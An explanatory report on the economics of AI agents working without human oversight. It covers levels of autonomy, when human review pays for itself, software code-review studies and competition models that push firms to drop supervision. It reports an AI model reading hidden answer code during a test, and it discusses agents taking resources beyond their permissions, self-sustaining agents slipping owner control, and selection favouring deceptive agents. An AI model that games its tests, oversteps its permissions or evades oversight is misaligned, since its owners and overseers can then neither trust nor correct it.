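# Unsupervised AI agents in the economy and the incentives to remove human oversight

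## What does it mean for an AI agent to work unsupervised?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. A chatbot that only drafts an email to a supplier is not an agent, but it would become one if it had access to the mail account and the company card. Most current agents consist of a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, inside a program that passes the model's instructions to the tools and the results back to the model until the task ends. Developers have built agents that fix software bugs, shop online and operate a computer through its screen much as a person would.

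A firm that uses an agent has to decide how much of its work a person should check. Checking costs wages and slows the agent down. Some argue that competition will therefore reward firms that stop checking, and that a growing share of economic activity will have no human oversight. But a firm pays for many of its agent's mistakes, which gives it a reason to keep someone in charge. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about the word "autonomous". People use it for an agent that runs all night, one that holds the company's bank details, or one that nobody watches, and an agent can be any one of these without being the others.

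### How long it works, what it may do, who checks it

Robotics researchers have long defined autonomy as "the ability to operate without a human operator for a protracted period of time". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) quotes this definition and narrows it to the extent to which an agent's developers designed it to run without the user's involvement. The paper distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that runs in the background all day with no one watching, and whose only tool is a calculator, has a great deal of autonomy but little agency. Giving it a browser and a code editor would increase its agency, while having it ask before it acts would reduce its autonomy.

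Agency in this sense is close to what a firm would call permissions. Some permissions are enforced regardless of what the agent does, such as a $5,000 limit on its payment card. Others work only if the agent follows them, such as an instruction to spend no more than $500 on any one order.

Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a mediocre one can run alone on a narrow, simple task. This matters for the argument about competition because firms choose how much autonomy to give their agents, and incentives can push them toward more or less of it.

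METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a well-known measure of duration, the "time horizon", for many leading models. It times skilled people on a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, marks values above 16 hours as unreliable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is below that limit, at about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relaying a report in The Information,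 puts recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. The human times for the new suite are mostly estimates, however, so the 12-hour figure remains safer to quote. Neither figure measures how long people leave agents alone. The hours indicate a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and an agent that succeeds typically finishes several times faster. Measuring how long agents run without anyone stepping in requires records of use.

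A firm would presumably want better than even odds of success before leaving an agent unsupervised, and real work is messier than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and success criteria that software can check. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents inside the company completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own by October 2026, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses a threshold of 80% success instead and finds that agents reach it only on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous requests and broken tools. These are research tasks at AI companies, and reordering stock for a shop may well be easier. Still, the results suggest that a long time horizon is weak evidence that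 a firm could safely leave an agent alone for that long.

### One purchasing agent, five roles for its owner

Feng and colleagues describe who checks an agent by classifying the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They hold the model, tools and request fixed and vary only the role. The same exercise works for an imaginary online shop that sells bicycle parts. Its purchasing agent can read stock and sales records, search suppliers' websites, write emails and pay with the shop's card. The owner wants brake pads and tyres in stock before spring.

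As an **operator**, the owner does the planning. She works out what is running low, chooses which suppliers to consider and decides the quantities. The agent helps when she asks, by summarising a price list or drafting an enquiry. It may suggest a supplier she has overlooked, but it acts on the suggestion only if she accepts it. She sends the order herself. This arrangement suits work where mistakes are expensive or where someone must be legally responsible for the decision.

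A **collaborator** shares the job. The agent drafts a plan and the owner rewrites parts of it. She negotiates with her old tyre supplier herself and has the agent compare prices for brake pads. They work in parallel on a shared order sheet, which she can edit at any time. When the agent finds that one wholesaler requires a login to see its prices, it tells her, and she lets it skip that wholesaler. If it starts repeating the same search or lists a supplier that does not exist, she takes over and finishes the task.

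When the owner is a **consultant**, the agent leads from start to finish and asks her about things only she knows, such as whether she would accept a later delivery for a lower price or expects the local race to sell more tyres this year. She can pause the agent, comment on the order sheet and ask it to redo a step. She may have no way to edit the sheet or take control, so she influences the order through what she tells the agent. The timing of the agent's questions matters a lot, because a question is of little use once the agent has chosen a supplier.

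The **approver** makes most of her decisions before the work begins. She lists the actions that need her permission, such as the first order from any new supplier and any payment above $500. The agent shows her its plan without waiting for comments, then chooses suppliers and quantities by itself. It contacts her when it needs a password or when it sends an approval prompt, which is a request for permission to take one particular action, such as placing an $1,800 order. If she refuses, it offers alternatives. The agent would ask a consultant what to buy, but it asks the approver to accept or refuse an order it has already chosen. It doesn't ask her about actions that aren't on her list, so it could charge $9,000 to the card in twenty orders of $450 each without sending a prompt, provided that none of the suppliers were new.

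*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes this role as suited to work with many small, low-risk decisions. It also warns that users who have stopped paying attention may approve whatever the agent proposes, and that an agent told to ask before "consequential" actions may not reliably recognise them.

When the owner is an **observer**, she gives no approvals. The agent plans, chooses and pays, and if one supplier rejects the card, it tries another. She can read a log of its activity but cannot comment on an order or change it. Her only control is an off-switch that stops everything at once. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors compound when nobody corrects them. They make exceptions for closed environments where the agent's actions cannot reach the outside world, and for work so complicated that a person's intervention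 makes the result worse.

The scheme has two gaps as a guide to human oversight. First, its "user" is whoever issues the request, which can be another AI agent. If the shop's stock-control agent requests the tyres and approves the payments, the purchasing agent has an approver, but no person has seen the request or the payments. Second, the roles describe a design, which may differ from what the person does. An owner who presses yes on every prompt still counts as an approver. Feng and colleagues make a related point when they compare an agent that earns revenue alone with one that needs a click first. They argue that the two carry similar risks if the user can supply the click with a simple approval.

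Their proposed test of autonomy does not close the second gap. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent falls short of a chosen success rate, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, then closer involvement, until it passes. This measures the least help the agent needs to do the job, but an owner may give it far more than that, or less.

### Before the action, during it or afterwards

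Another way to classify supervision is by when a person steps in. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the agent acts without approval while a person watches and can stop it. Someone may also check the results afterwards, for example by auditing the month's invoices. In the rest of this report, an agent is unsupervised if no person approves its actions beforehand or watches them as they happen, even if someone checks the results later.

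Suppose the shop's agent means to order 120 tyres and orders 1,200. An owner in the loop can stop the order before it is sent, if she reads the number in the approval prompt. An owner on the loop sees the order in the log a few minutes later, stops the agent and asks the supplier to cancel. She has to be quick, because the agent may have placed several more orders in the time she would take to place one. An owner who checks at the end of the month finds 1,200 tyres in the stockroom. She can try to return them and tighten the rules for the next month. If an action can't be reversed, such as sending the customer list to a stranger, a late check can only help prevent it from happening again.

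The five roles do not correspond exactly to these terms. An approver is in the loop for the payments on her list but may be out of it for the rest. An observer is on the loop while she has the log open. When she goes to bed, the agent becomes unsupervised, even though its software has not changed. It makes more sense to ask which actions go unsupervised, and for how long, than to classify whole agents as supervised or unsupervised. The same shop could require approval for new suppliers, watch large orders as they go out, and review inner tube purchases only in the quarterly accounts.

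### Resources the owner asked for, and resources the agent took

Acquiring resources, which writers on AI risk often worry about, is an ordinary part of some agents' work. A purchasing agent buys stock, a sales agent brings in revenue, and an agent that builds software may rent computing time to finish the job. If the owner asked for these things and the agent got them by means she allowed, the amount is no sign of trouble. An agent that runs its own program on a customer's server, or moves money out of an account it was only meant to read, has taken something without permission, and that is a problem even if the amount is trivial.

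The awkward cases are those where the owner approved the goal but never considered the means. For example, an agent told to keep a shop in stock at the lowest cost might open a line of credit in the shop's name. The owner wanted the stock but did not agree to borrow. METR (2026) found a smaller example when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model was supposed to aim for a high score, but the hidden code was off limits.

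There are also actions the owner has no right to authorize. She can give the agent access to her own accounts, but not permission to copy a competitor's customer records. If she orders it to copy them, the agent takes what belongs to someone else even though it is obeying its owner. This is misuse by the owner, and a stricter approval prompt would not prevent it, since she would approve.

Whether an agent is supervised is a separate question from whether it stays within its permissions. An agent may work alone for a month without breaking them, or break them while someone is watching the log.

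### An agent without a supervisor and an agent without an owner

The agent belongs to the shop's owner, however little she supervises it. She pays for the model and the computing, keeps the profit, and can stop the agent by cancelling the card. A self-sustaining agent earns enough to pay for its own computing and can keep running without an owner's money. An agent can be unsupervised without being self-sustaining, or the reverse. An unsupervised agent may lose money every week and depend on its owner's subsidy, while an agent that covers all its costs may have an owner who approves each payment.

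Earning a profit is also not quite enough for an agent to do without an owner. If the revenue goes into the shop's bank account and the agent runs on the shop's hosting contract, the owner can end the arrangement whenever she likes. The agent would need to control the money and some way to buy computing with it. Whether any agent could do this is an open question.

The two cases also have different causes. Competition can give a firm a reason to stop having a person approve an agent's actions, because its rivals may save wages and time that way, but it gives the firm no comparable reason to give up the agent's profits. A self-sustaining agent would more likely come about because someone released one on purpose, because an owner lost interest in an agent that was still earning, or because an agent took control of funds and computing without permission. Oversight would then be harder, since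 there would be no firm to sue, fine or persuade to put a person back in charge.

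## What does a firm gain by removing the human reviewer?

A firm that stops having a person approve its agent's actions saves the reviewer's wages. Tasks also finish sooner, the agent can keep working after the staff go home, and one employee can look after more agents. The value of these gains depends heavily on the work, and a firm can often get part of them by reviewing later or less often.

### Speed, nights and the number of agents

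Suppose the bicycle shop's purchasing agent needs six minutes of computing to restock brake pads and stops four times to ask the owner for approval. She takes five minutes to answer each request, so the task takes 26 minutes. If she switches to an agent that runs ten times faster, the computing takes 0.6 minutes but the approvals still take 20. The task then takes 20.6 minutes, only about a fifth less than before. Without the approvals, the faster agent would finish in 0.6 minutes.

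Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If one part of a process takes a fraction p of the total time and is made s times faster, the whole process runs 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Here p is 6/26 and s is 10, so the whole process runs 1.26 times faster. An infinitely fast agent would raise this only to 1.3.

Dropping the approvals saves 20 minutes with either agent, but it makes the slow one about four times faster and the fast one 34 times faster. Approval therefore seems to limit a firm's output more as agents improve, provided the firm has more work to give them. A shop that restocks once a week would save 20 minutes a week and might not care.

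The five-minute figure also assumes the owner is at her desk. A prompt that arrives at six in the evening may wait until nine the next morning. A week has 168 hours, so answering prompts around the clock would take more than four full-time employees working 40 hours each. It is much cheaper to let the agent finish what it can overnight and check the results in the morning. Some coding agents already work this way. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes "async" agents, which take on a task such as fixing a bug, work on it alone on a remote machine and hand back a proposed change. Nobody approves the individual steps, but a developer can still reject the result. This works less well for purchasing than for code, because an order takes effect when the agent sends it, while a code change doesn't affect the main program until someone accepts it.

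The approvals also limit how many agents the owner can run. If she spends the full five minutes reading each prompt, she can handle three tasks an hour, however many agents she has. The slow agent takes up 20 of every 26 minutes of her time and the fast one 20 of every 20.6, so she could supervise 1.3 slow agents or about one fast one. If she dropped the approvals and spent one minute checking each finished task, she could handle 60 tasks an hour, which is still fewer than the 100 a single fast agent could finish. For many firms, being able to run more agents is probably a bigger gain than finishing each task sooner, since a delay on one task matters less when other agents are working in the meantime.

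### Gwern's case for agents and Barak's reply

The independent writer Gwern made a broader version of the argument about delay in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that predates today's coding agents. He was responding to a proposal to make AI safe by limiting it to giving advice. Such a "tool AI" is like a route planner, which suggests a way home and leaves the driving to a person. An agent that needs approval for every action is similar, so his argument applies to approval prompts too.

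Gwern thinks that agents will beat tools partly because they are better at acting. He points out that if a person overseeing a trading algorithm accounts for half the delay in its decisions, no improvement to the algorithm can more than double their speed while that person remains. In high-frequency trading, that would be a severe disadvantage. He also argues that people eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

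Gwern also thinks that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. A trial that analyses its results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the sample that a fixed design would need. An AI system can similarly choose which data to train on, how long to compute or when to look something up. Gwern adds a proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and so function as a tool. As he acknowledges, the proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and a firm that employs an approver is presumably not sure that its agent has.

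The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied that tools and agents will specialise. He accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he doesn't claim that humans must always be in the loop. He disagrees about where the intelligence comes from. A model can go through trillions of training steps on a fixed body of text, which would be impossible if it had to act and wait for a reward each time. Barak therefore expects most of the intelligence to come from large predictive models, with a light "adapter" on top that turns one into a chatbot or a stock trader. He estimated that the predictive model accounted for 99.9% of the computing in systems like GPT-3.5. His argument weakens if developers use a much larger share for training by trial and error.

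Barak's example is a good answer to the claim about learning because it shows that a system can acquire most of its abilities without acting. But it doesn't affect the claim about delay. A trading firm whose model learned everything from static text still has to decide whether a person should approve each trade. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together could slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to remain. To know which consideration matters more in a particular case, a firm has to compare what a review costs with what it prevents.

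### When is a review worth its cost?

If nobody reviews an action, the firm's expected loss is the chance that the action is harmful times what the harm would cost the firm. A reviewer prevents part of that loss, in proportion to the catch rate, which is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops. A firm that wants to minimise its costs should therefore review an action when

**chance of harm × catch rate × loss to the firm > review cost**

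Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 1,000 is harmful, each harmful action costs the firm $2,000, and each review costs $0.60 (about a minute of an employee's time at $36 an hour). Without review, the expected loss is $2 per action. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions saves the firm $1.80 per action, three times the cost of the review. At a catch rate of 13.6%, a figure from an experiment with human approvers, the review saves only $0.27, so the firm is better off without it. With these numbers, the reviewer has to catch at least 30% of harmful actions to cover the cost of the review.

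The firm can apply the rule to each type of action separately. The bicycle shop might stop reviewing orders for inner tubes, where a mistake costs $20, and keep reviewing any action that involves its customer records. Review becomes less valuable as agents make fewer mistakes. If only one action in 10,000 is harmful, even the reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions saves an average of just $0.18 per action. Faster agents also weaken the case for review, because a minute's delay holds up more work. But as firms come to trust agents, they may give them access to larger sums of money, which would make review more valuable because more could be lost.

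The rule leaves out the cost of good actions that reviewers sometimes block. It also relies on average losses, which understate how much a loss that would bankrupt the firm matters. Finally, the firm may only know how often its agent causes harm because someone has been checking. If it stops checking, it could miss an increase in harmful actions, at least until a customer complains.

The firm's own loss may be only part of the harm. Suppose a harmful action does $10,000 of damage, $2,000 to the firm and $8,000 to customers whose details the agent has leaked. The reviewer with the 13.6% catch rate then prevents an average of $1.36 of damage per action, more than twice the cost of the review. The firm's share of that saving is only $0.27, less than the review costs, so it drops the review. Over 100,000 actions, the firm gains about $33,000 and its customers lose about $109,000. Legal liability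 could narrow this gap by making the firm pay for more of the harm.

### What if checking is the scarce resource?

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy around the cost of verification, which includes approving an agent's work, auditing it later and taking responsibility for the outcome. They assume that the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the result falls much less, because it depends on human time and on how long people have to wait to find out whether something worked.

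They use the two costs to divide work into four zones. The names in the table are theirs, and the examples are added here.

| | Cheap to automate | Hard to automate |
|---|---|---|
| **Affordable to verify** | Safe Industrial Zone: matching invoices to deliveries | Human Artisan Zone: straightening a bent wheel |
| **Too expensive to verify** | Runaway Risk Zone: a long program that nobody has time to read | Pure Tacit Zone: deciding whether to trust a new business partner |

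On this account, chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code spread first because a person can judge the output in seconds. As agents take on longer tasks, more of the work becomes cheap to do but too expensive to check. Firms still have a reason to deploy the agents, since the firms keep the gains and other people bear part of the risk. Catalini and colleagues call that risk a "Trojan Horse" externality. It is the same problem as the $8,000 of leaked customer details, but across the whole economy.

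They also expect the supply of human checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing its simpler parts, which firms are automating first. Meanwhile, senior staff are turning what they know into training data for the systems that will replace them. In the shop example, the review cost would rise over time even if other wages stayed the same.

The widening gap between what agents can do and what people can check follows almost directly from assuming that the cost of automation falls exponentially while human biology keeps the cost of checking high. The theory therefore depends heavily on checking being hard to make cheaper, and often it isn't. A card limit stops a $9,000 order without taking up anyone's time, and software tests can run thousands of times a day. Catalini and colleagues agree that better monitoring tools and training can expand the capacity to verify, and recommend investing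 in both. They are more sceptical of using AI to check AI, because a checker with the same blind spots as the agent would create false confidence. Shared blind spots lower the catch rate, but not necessarily to zero. With the earlier figures, an automated reviewer that costs one cent per action pays for itself if it catches more than 0.5% of harmful actions, but the danger is that the firm treats it as though it caught nearly all of them.

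The theory also gives more weight to the amount of human checking than to its quality. If approvers catch only 13.6% of harmful actions, doubling the number of reviews will leave most of the harm in place. A firm with such weak reviews needs to improve them or use a different safeguard before adding reviewers.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, estimates the stakes for the whole economy by comparing two extremes. In "Tool World", AI only makes human workers and researchers more productive. In "Agent World", AI can replace them, and people can make as many copies of it as the available computing allows. Sytsma ran a growth model of both worlds many times for 2025 to 2045, varying uncertain quantities such as how much computing an agent needs. Agent World grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year (median 2.6),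 and its GDP was about 3.6 times larger by 2045. A steady gap of 3.8 points would only about double relative GDP in 20 years, so a minority of runs with explosive growth probably raises that ratio. In around 2% of runs, Tool World grew faster because the agents were inefficient and short of computing.

Sytsma acknowledges two assumptions that favour Agent World. The problem of making agents safe has already been solved there, and growth in Tool World is limited by human population growth. The comparison also has no approval step, and an agent that does a researcher's job but asks a person before spending money would not fit neatly into either world. The estimate is therefore closer to the possible gain from letting AI replace human labour than to the gain from removing reviewers, which could be much smaller. Most of the extra growth also goes to the economy at large, so an individual firm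 would not count that part when deciding whether to keep a reviewer.

### A software company with twice the code to review

The best evidence that human review slows production comes from software. Developers usually submit a change as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before anyone merges it into the main version of the program. AI has made writing the change much faster, but for a while the review process stayed the same.

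*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) stud
ies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers started using AI tools at different times, the researchers could compare how each developer's output changed after starting with how output changed over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

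The company roughly met its target. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of this increase came from company-wide trends, and the researchers' main estimate of the effect of AI use is smaller, at 1.46-fold. They found no sign that developers were splitting their work into smaller pieces to hit the target, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

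Meanwhile, the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment. Late in the period, the company began approving some changes automatically.

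This supports the claim by Catalini and colleagues that checking is scarce. The company was generous with AI tools, but its reviewers still couldn't keep up. After adjusting for size, changes written with AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month. Although review was weaker, developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that counting reversals and quick fixes misses security holes, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. An increase in those problems could take longer to appear than the study lasted.

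The study doesn't measure how much the company gained from the weaker review. The estimate of 1.46 times includes the changes that came with AI, such as the move to automated reviewers, and no comparison group kept full human review. Along with the savings, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. The company may not be typical, since it placed no limits on AI spending and much of its code was new. In its older repositories, the effect of AI was small and not statistically significant.

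Other software firms have had the same problem, and their developers disagree about what to do. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one side that sees human review as the bottleneck preventing AI from delivering its promised gains, and another that wants people to remain accountable at every step. StrongDM, a software company, has adopted the first view and gives its agents the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

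### More code than anyone uses

Demirer and colleagues studied what happens to the extra code after developers write it. They combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer from exactly a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately. Their results cover AI that completes lines of code, interactive agents that a developer watches, and the async agents that work alone.

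Together, the three kinds of tool increased the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, the packaged versions that people can install, by 30%. Lines of code increased more than 17-fold. Some of that increase may be padding, since coding agents tend to be wordy, but the number of releases doesn't depend on their length.

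Some of the increase in commits could reflect busy periods in which developers both tried new tools and wrote more code. To check this, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a tool without AI, and found a lasting increase of about 23%, far below the 109% they found for the interactive agents.

To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a series of stages, each combining the previous stage's output with new effort. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between code and the human effort needed to turn it into a finished product, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. A value of zero would mean the two had to be combined in fixed proportions, and a value above one would mean extra code could largely make up for missing effort. With the values that best fit the data on code completion, their formula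 implies that an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only about 60% if human effort there stayed the same. Agents can exceed that limit because they also do some of the later work. The researchers expect the bottleneck to keep moving toward the final product as AI improves.

The gap between 180% and 30% reflects more than human review. Someone also has to decide what to build, test it and prepare it for release, and a firm that fired its reviewers would still have to do these things. The model also can't be used to predict what would happen without review, because it assumes that AI output is useless until a person has checked it, except where the AI needs no checking at all. But the company that He and colleagues studied was merging nearly a third of its changes without human review, and at least some of them presumably worked.

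Even a release may not be worth much to the firm. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before mid-2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any app marketplace they studied. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be bad, or people may have no time to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between the two. Either way, a developer who dropped review to publish more apps would save time on each one but could end up with no more users.

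## Would competition force every firm to follow?

The savings from dropping review give a single firm a reason to do it. The competition argument goes further and claims that the firm's rivals would have to do the same, even if they wanted to keep a person in charge. It has five steps:

1. A firm whose agents work unsupervised can sell more cheaply or deliver faster than a firm whose agents wait for approval.
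2. Buyers reward the lower price or the speed.
3. The firm's rivals must copy it or lose business.
4. No firm can afford to hold back alone, and none can trust the others to keep a promise to hold back together.
5. Oversight therefore falls below the level that all the firms would choose if they could decide jointly.

A firm may drop review even without pressure from competitors. In the earlier example of the leaked customer details, the firm dropped it because most of the harm fell on its customers, and it would have done the same with no competitors. The competition argument also covers firms that find review worthwhile, or that care about their customers, but drop review because of competition.

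The second step is probably the weakest, because buyers who hear that a shop's agent leaked addresses may prefer a slower shop. The "must" in the third step is also too strong, since a shop that loses 3% of its customers to a faster rival can carry on as before.

### Natural selection, chains of firms and gradual disempowerment

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, compares the process to evolution in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs variation, some inheritance of traits, and differences in how well the variants spread. Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet all three conditions, because developers build many different agents, new agents keep features of old ones, and firms run more copies of those that do well. He expects selection to favour selfish traits, such as deceiving people and gaining influence over them.

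In this version of the argument, oversight can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. Suppose shops prefer AI purchasing agents that interrupt them less, and developers build each new agent on the most popular existing one. After several generations, the agents may hardly ever ask for permission, although no shop owner chose that. Selection can also work in the owners' favour, but only against faults they notice. If they cancel their subscriptions to agents that overspend, for example, agents that keep to a budget will spread.

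In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines a "production web", a chain of companies that automate their management and trade mostly with each other because automated companies close deals faster. Each company does roughly what its owners asked, but together they use up things that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water. By the time people understand this, they can no longer stop it. If one company held back, another would take its place.

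In Critch's story, firms face pressure from trading partners as well as rivals. If a tyre wholesaler's agent holds a price for only 30 seconds, a bicycle shop owner who takes five minutes to answer an approval prompt cannot get that price, even if no other bicycle shop in town uses an agent. If most buyers are automated firms, fewer people can notice a careless seller and go elsewhere.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that companies with strict human oversight will be at a significant disadvantage, perhaps to the point of becoming uncompetitive, but its main concern is the later effect on society. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP and pay for labour about 60%, so the economy largely consists of people producing things for other people. If AI does the work, most people would no longer have influence over the economy through their wages.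 States funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to their citizens.

A law that binds every firm could stop the race, but Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that gain from replacing people to spend some of the proceeds on influencing policy and public opinion, which would make such a law harder to pass or keep. In Hendrycks's version, a law that requires agents to ask for human approval would do little if the agents have become good at getting it. In all three versions, the claim that firms that keep human oversight lose out is a prediction rather than a measured result.

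### A game between two shops

A small game shows how firms can end up with less oversight than any of them wants. Two bicycle shops each decide whether to supervise their purchasing agents. The table gives one shop's yearly profit in invented units. The other shop faces the same choices.

| This shop's choice | Rival supervises | Rival stops supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Supervise | 10 | 5 |
| Stop supervising | 14 | 8 |
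| Stop supervising, with a liability cost of 5 | 9 | 3 |

Without the liability cost, each shop earns 10 if both supervise their agents. If only one stops supervising, it can undercut its rival and earns 14, while the rival drops to 5. If both stop, neither has a price advantage, but both still have to pay for their agents' mistakes, so they earn 8 each.

Each shop earns more by stopping supervision whatever its rival does. It earns 14 instead of 10 if the rival supervises, and 8 instead of 5 if the rival stops. Both shops therefore stop and earn 8 each, though they would have earned 10 each if both had kept supervising. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to supervise would not help by itself, since each shop would still earn more by breaking it.

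Suppose a court makes unsupervised shops pay for harm to customers, at an average cost of 5 a year. A shop that stops supervising alone now gets 9 instead of 14, and if both stop, they get 3 each. Supervising therefore earns more whether the other shop supervises (10 against 9) or stops (5 against 3). Both shops supervise, neither pays the liability cost, and each earns 2 more than it did without liability.

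This works only if the cost exceeds 4. Below 3, each shop still does better by stopping supervision, whether or not its rival supervises. Between 3 and 4, each shop does best by doing the opposite of its rival. At 3.5, for example, stopping earns 10.5 against a supervised rival. Against an unsupervised rival, stopping earns 4.5 and supervising earns 5. One shop would probably end up supervising and the other not.

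The risk of losing customers, like liability, can give shops a reason to keep supervising. Suppose some customers leave when they notice that a shop has stopped supervising, so that stopping alone earns 9 rather than 14, while the other figures stay the same. Each shop then earns more by supervising if its rival does, and by stopping if its rival stops. An agreement to supervise can last because neither shop gains by breaking it as long as the other keeps it. But if both have already stopped, neither gains by being the first to resume supervision.

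Shops also compete with the same rivals year after year. A shop that breaks an agreement gains 4 in the first year, then loses 2 in every later year if its rival stops supervising in response. With the original figures and no expected end to the competition, keeping the agreement pays if a shop values next year's profit at two-thirds or more of this year's. The shop must also be able to tell whether its rival is cheating, which is hard because an owner who approves every prompt without reading it looks much like a careful one to outsiders.

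### An arms race over automation

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) prove a similar result about layoffs for any number of firms. A firm that replaces a worker with AI saves money, but the worker has less to spend, and most of the lost spending would have gone to the firm's rivals. Each firm therefore keeps all of its savings and bears only part of the damage to demand.

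In their basic model, N identical firms each choose what share of their tasks to automate. Automating a task saves s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. It also removes an amount ℓ of spending from the whole sector, of which each firm loses ℓ/N. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, at a rate k. If the answers lie between 0 and 1, the two shares are:

**Best for each firm acting alone: (s − ℓ/N) / k**

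**Best for all the firms together: (s − ℓ) / k**

The difference, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, grows with the number of firms. A monopolist bears the whole loss of demand, so it automates the jointly best share.

One of their examples, scaled to a wage of $100 per task, has seven firms and AI that costs $30 per task, so each automated task saves $70. A laid-off worker recovers 30% of the lost pay elsewhere and would have spent half of the rest on the sector's products, so the sector loses $35 in sales per automated task (ℓ). The firm that automates the task bears only $5 of that loss, because it is spread across all seven. With k at $100, every firm automates 65% of its tasks, although a 35% share would maximize their combined profit. Compared with no automation, a firm's profit per task would be about $6.13 higher at 35% but is only about $1.63 higher at 65%, and workers lose as well.

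The formula for a firm's best share of tasks to automate does not include its rivals' choices. A firm that foresees the whole process and knows what every rival will do still automates 65%. A pact between six of the seven firms would cut their share to 40% if it held, but each member would earn more by returning to 65%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms cannot see how much their rivals automate. Much of the investment is also hard to reverse, so retaliation comes too late to undo it. Of the policies they compare, only a tax on automated tasks, $30 per task in this example, brings the firms to the jointly best share.

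Some of this also applies to oversight. If one shop's agent leaks customer data and buyers become wary of every shop that uses an agent, the careless shop keeps the money it saved on review but shares the loss of trust with its competitors. The more shops there are, the smaller its share of that loss. A pact to keep supervising agents would have the same weakness as a pact on automation, and liability for the harm would work much like the tax.

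In another version of the model, AI raises output as well as cutting costs. Each firm then automates more to take customers from its rivals, but when all of them do so, no firm's market share changes. Shops that drop approvals to deliver faster could likewise end up with the same market share as before.

Other parts don't carry over:

- The damage in the model comes from lost wages. A firm that lets its reviewers go also cuts some wages, but the main concern about oversight is what the agents then do.
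- AI in the model does every task at least as well as a person, so there are no accidents. A real firm loses money when its agent orders 1,200 tyres instead of 120, however many competitors it has.
- The firms would all be better off with less automation, so they have a common interest in restraint. When an agent's mistakes hurt only customers, the firms may have no such interest, and even a pact that everyone kept would not protect the customers.
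- A monopolist is the best case for demand but could be the worst for oversight, because unhappy customers have nowhere else to go.

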